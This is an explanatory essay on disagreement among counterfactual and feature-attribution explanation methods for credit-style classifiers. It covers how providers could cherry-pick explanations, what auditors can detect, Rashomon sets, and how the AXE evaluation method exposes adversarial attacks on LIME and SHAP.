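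A consensus can be false even if every explanation behind it is correct. The debt option (income 3, debts 1) and the guarantor option (income 3, guarantor) share only the higher income, but raising income alone doesn't get the applicant approved. Making all the changes from both options does get the applicant approved, but includes a change the applicant doesn't need.

Brughmans and colleagues describe research on training models so that their explanations agree. This may make a provider's choice of explanation method less important, but agreement produced by training is no longer evidence that the explanations are accurate.

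In practice, people often settle disagreements by the reputation of the method. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of attributions for the same prediction. In 86% of responses, participants relied on arbitrary rules of thumb, such as favouring one method, or did not know how to decide. They chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

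The counterfactual ensemble from Stępka and colleagues checks validity first, then chooses by stated criteria rather than by vote. More generally, an evaluator can use disagreement to decide where to query the model. Adding votes may only repeat the same mistake, but querying the model on an input where two rules disagree tests at least one of them.

### How much counterfactual methods disagree

Brughmans and colleagues measured how much freedom this disagreement gives a provider. Their experiment with ten counterfactual methods on 40 datasets also covered Anchors and SHAP, and produced 192,000 explanations of random forests and neural networks. For each case, they calculated two shares:

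exclusion = features that at least one explanation leaves out / all features

span = features that at least one explanation includes / all features

With the ten counterfactual methods, exclusion averaged 99.6% for both kinds of model, so a provider could nearly always keep a particular feature out of an explanation by switching methods. Including a chosen feature was harder. Span averaged 62% for the random forests and 63% for the neural networks, and it varied from about 20% to 100% between datasets.

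One example concerns a woman whom a model of the Adult census data places in the lower income group. Four methods changed her race and two changed her sex, while two versions of NICE changed only her capital gains, from 0 to 8,614. A provider could choose one of the NICE explanations, and she would not learn that other counterfactuals involved race or sex. (Those counterfactuals also changed other features, so they don't prove that race or sex was necessary for the result.)

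The exclusion figure is less alarming than it seems, because a short counterfactual leaves out most features anyway. NICE(spars) changed about 16% of the features on average for random forests, so that method alone would give an exclusion of about 84%. Methods that make many unnecessary changes, by contrast, increase the span.

The model also limits what a provider can hide. In the loan example, every valid counterfactual changes income, so the provider cannot hide that feature. Some valid counterfactuals leave out debts and some leave out the guarantor, so the exclusion over all valid counterfactuals is two of the three features, or 2/3.

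Whether this freedom is harmful depends on who uses it. Brughmans and colleagues, drawing on *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), note that a doctor and a patient usually want the same thing, while a bank and a refused applicant may not. The 2022 paper argues that no principled way exists to choose among counterfactuals, so the provider has considerable discretion. Providers can also influence explanations without switching methods. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) identifies six stages at which a provider can influence an explanation, including the choice of training data, model and parameters.

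### What counts as cherry-picking?

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob's model rejects Alice's loan application. Bob tells her that earning €10,000 more and working two more years would have led to approval. This is true, but being a man would also have led to approval. Bob has stated a preference for counterfactuals with fewer changes, so by his own standard he should have given Alice the explanation about gender.

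The formal definition starts with every counterfactual that the provider's chosen models and methods produce for an input x. A ranking puts them in order, with a fixed rule for ties. A counterfactual e is cherry-picked if

rankₓ(e) > 1

That is, the provider gives something other than the top-ranked counterfactual. In the loan example, a lender who ranks by Gower distance has to give the debt option. A lender who ranks by the number of changes also needs a rule for ties, because both options change two features.

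The definition assumes that the provider fixes the ranking before seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues show how a provider can cheat by choosing it afterwards. In their example, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. One counterfactual changes her gender and raises her income to €28,000. Another keeps her gender but changes her income to €26,000, her age to 31 and her job to a permanent one. The first ranks higher if fewer changes are better, but the second ranks higher under a standard distance measure, at 1.025 against 1.044. A provider who prefers to hide gender can announce the distance as the criterion.

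The definition also doesn't cover a provider who announces in advance that explanations will never mention gender. Such a provider would follow the stated ranking and still hide the same fact. Hinns and colleagues assume that the procedure is sound and don't address whether it is fair.

### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues consider three levels of access. With full access, the auditor has the code, the models, the random seeds and the stated ranking, and can rerun everything. They tested this case on the Adult data with a random forest, running DiCE with ten random seeds. The provider secretly avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to rank by distance, the auditor could see that some of the reported counterfactuals were not the closest.

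When the provider instead claimed to minimise the number of changes, there were no discrepancies in the first ten cases but eight in the first 100. At that rate, a random sample of ten cases would miss the selection about 43% of the time, and the auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of catching it.

An auditor with partial access may not have the seeds or the model. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the counterfactual search, each with and without the ban on sensitive features. In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs, the restricted version changed fewer features on average across 500 cases. Selection can therefore improve the usual scores, partly because searching fewer features can be easier. Changing the seeds often affected the results more than the restriction did, and switching to another version of DiCE affected them more than either. So an auditor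 who sees only average distance, sparsity or realism can't tell deliberate selection from ordinary variation.

Dishonest explanations are almost impossible to detect from the explanations alone. If the provider could have used any model and any explanation method, every counterfactual could be the honest output of some combination. Detection may be possible if the provider claims to use a simple model, such as a linear one without interactions. Suppose refused applicants compare their counterfactuals and find that women need an income above €50,000, while men need one below it. In a linear model without interactions, a higher income can't raise one group's scores and lower another's, so the provider's claim must be false.

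The experiments cover one dataset and one family of methods, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. They also concern a narrower question than whether the model discriminates. An auditor who can query Bob's model can submit Alice's application with only the gender changed. The approval shows that gender affects the decision, whatever Bob chose to tell Alice.

Hinns and colleagues recommend restricting the provider's choices in advance over trying to detect cherry-picking later:

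- Developers of explanation methods should let users control every random seed.
- Providers should disclose the full procedure, including parameters, seeds and the search budget, stated as a number of evaluations because running time depends on the hardware.
- Where a method has to be random, a policy should fix the seeds in advance or require results from many seeds.
- Auditors should rerun the procedure and test how much the results depend on the seeds and other choices.
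- Regulators should agree on standard rankings, constraints and methods for each field, such as banking.

Rerunning the provider's stated procedure shows that it could have produced the explanation, but not whether the provider also tried other procedures. Brughmans and colleagues suggest that providers justify their choices to an independent third party. They also consider showing people every counterfactual so that the provider has nothing to select, but this could overwhelm applicants and reveal trade secrets. Combining the counterfactuals into a summary might not resolve the disagreement, because different methods could produce different summaries.

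### When several models fit equally well

Explanations can also differ because they describe different models. A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well but may work differently. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) points out that when there are several such models, it is not obvious which counterfactual to give.

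Suppose the lender's records contain no applicants with guarantors, and a second model ignores guarantors and approves anyone with an income of at least 3 and at most one debt. The two models agree on every recorded applicant but disagree on four possible inputs with a guarantor. The debts rule is true only of the second model, and the guarantor option is valid only for the loan model. An evaluator who didn't know that the explanations came from different models would think they contradicted each other, even though each is true of its own model.

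*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* concludes that explanations should differ when two models make similar predictions for different reasons, since this may be the only sign that one of them uses race or sex. It also concludes that explanations for realistic inputs should be the same if the models work the same way on those inputs and differ only on unrealistic ones. The paper applies these ideas to AXE, a method for evaluating feature attributions.

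### How AXE works

Rawal and colleagues designed AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation) to score explanations without a reference. They require three things of an evaluation:

- **Local contextualization:** it shouldn't always favour the same explanation for different inputs.
- **Model relativism:** it shouldn't always favour the same explanation for different models.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** it shouldn't depend on how the model treats artificial inputs unlike the real data.

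Reference tests can fail the first two requirements, as the examples with linear coefficients showed, and sensitivity tests fail the third. One sensitivity test, PGI, adds random noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. Rawal and colleagues object that LIME and SHAP also work by changing inputs artificially. With a suitable kind of noise, the test becomes almost the same calculation as the explanation method, so that method scores best because of how the test is designed.

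Choosing the amount of noise is also a problem. In one example, a model's decision depends only on whether feature X₁ is positive, and the input being explained has X₁ = 2. A little noise never makes X₁ negative, so PGI gives the correct explanation a score of 0. Noise large enough to make X₁ negative often creates inputs unlike any real record.

AXE instead asks whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to recover the model's output from similar real cases:

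1. For one input, take the n features with the largest scores in its explanation, ignoring their signs.
2. Remove all other features from the dataset.
3. Find the k records closest to the input on the remaining features.
4. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for those records.
5. Repeat this for every input and calculate how often the prediction is right.

The evaluator can also repeat the procedure for every value of n and combine the results. Each explanation gets its own set of neighbours, and the comparison uses the model's outputs, not the true labels.

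Suppose the dataset contains each of the 32 loan inputs once. If an explanation ranks income first, the applicant's nearest neighbours are the eight inputs with income 2, and the model refuses all of them. If it ranks debts first, the neighbours are the eight inputs with two debts, and the model refuses 75% of them. So the explanation that ranks income first is better. But a majority vote would predict refusal in both cases, so a score that counted only correct votes couldn't distinguish the two explanations for this applicant. The refusal rates, 100% and 75%, are also the precisions of the rules "income is 2" and "debts are 2", so AXE closely resembles a rule check.

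### How well AXE detects misleading explanations

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE with a known attack on LIME and SHAP. The attacker builds a model that uses race or sex to decide on real records but uses a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that these methods generate. LIME or SHAP then ranks the harmless feature as most important. The test covered ten combinations of dataset and attack, with data on credit, reoffending and crime. For each combination, the researchers wrote explanations that correctly ranked the protected feature first and others that ranked a harmless feature first.

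AXE gave the correct explanations a higher average score than the misleading ones in all ten settings. PGI failed to do so in three settings, and PGU, which adds noise to the features that an explanation ranks as unimportant, failed in seven. In one credit example, AXE scored the correct explanations at 1.00 and the misleading ones at 0.68, while PGI scored them at 0.03 and 0.15. These failures are direct evidence of a shared error, because an attack designed to fool LIME and SHAP also fooled tests that rely on similar artificial inputs. The 2026 paper reports the same ten results in terms of Rashomon sets.

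The 100% success rate was on a fairly easy task. Each model's decisions on real records depended on a single feature, and AXE only had to compare explanations that named one feature each. If decisions depend on a combination of features, as when a model approves women with high incomes and men with low ones, neither feature may predict much alone, so AXE needs to consider both together.

AXE also can't distinguish a feature that the model uses from one that merely predicts its decisions. Suppose nobody in the lender's records has a guarantor and debts always fall as income rises, with three debts at income 1, two at income 2, and so on. Everyone with the applicant's debts then also has the applicant's income, so AXE gives both features a perfect score. Only an unusual application, such as income 2 with no debts, would show the difference, and the on-manifold principle excludes such inputs.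 AXE would likewise fail to distinguish race from postcode if a bank's model used race and the bank's records linked the two closely.

### What rules and counterfactuals would need

Rawal and colleagues developed AXE only for feature attributions on tabular data. One could score a rule or counterfactual by applying AXE to the features it mentions, but this would lose most of its content. "Income at most 2", "income at least 2" and "raise income to 3" would all get the same score. The last is an invalid counterfactual for the applicant, even though income predicts the refusal perfectly. AXE measures whether features are enough to predict the present decision, not whether changing them as a counterfactual specifies would lead to a different decision.

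A version for rules wouldn't need nearest neighbours, because the rule selects the records to compare. The evaluator could measure the share of matching records that get the stated decision, which is the rule's precision on recorded data. This measure depends on the case and the model and uses no artificial inputs, so it meets all three requirements. The evaluator would also need to set a minimum number of matching records and compare the result with the model's overall refusal rate. But if the records contain no guarantors, the false debts rule would still get a perfect score.

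A version for counterfactuals would have to use real cases near both the original input and the changed one. For "raise income to 3", these would include people with income 3, two debts and no guarantor, whom the model rejects, so the advice would correctly fail the test. If the records contained no such people, the evaluator would have to query the model, which violates the on-manifold principle. One reason to limit the principle for counterfactuals is that an applicant who follows the advice will submit the changed application, and the model will be applied to it whether or not the records contain anyone similar.
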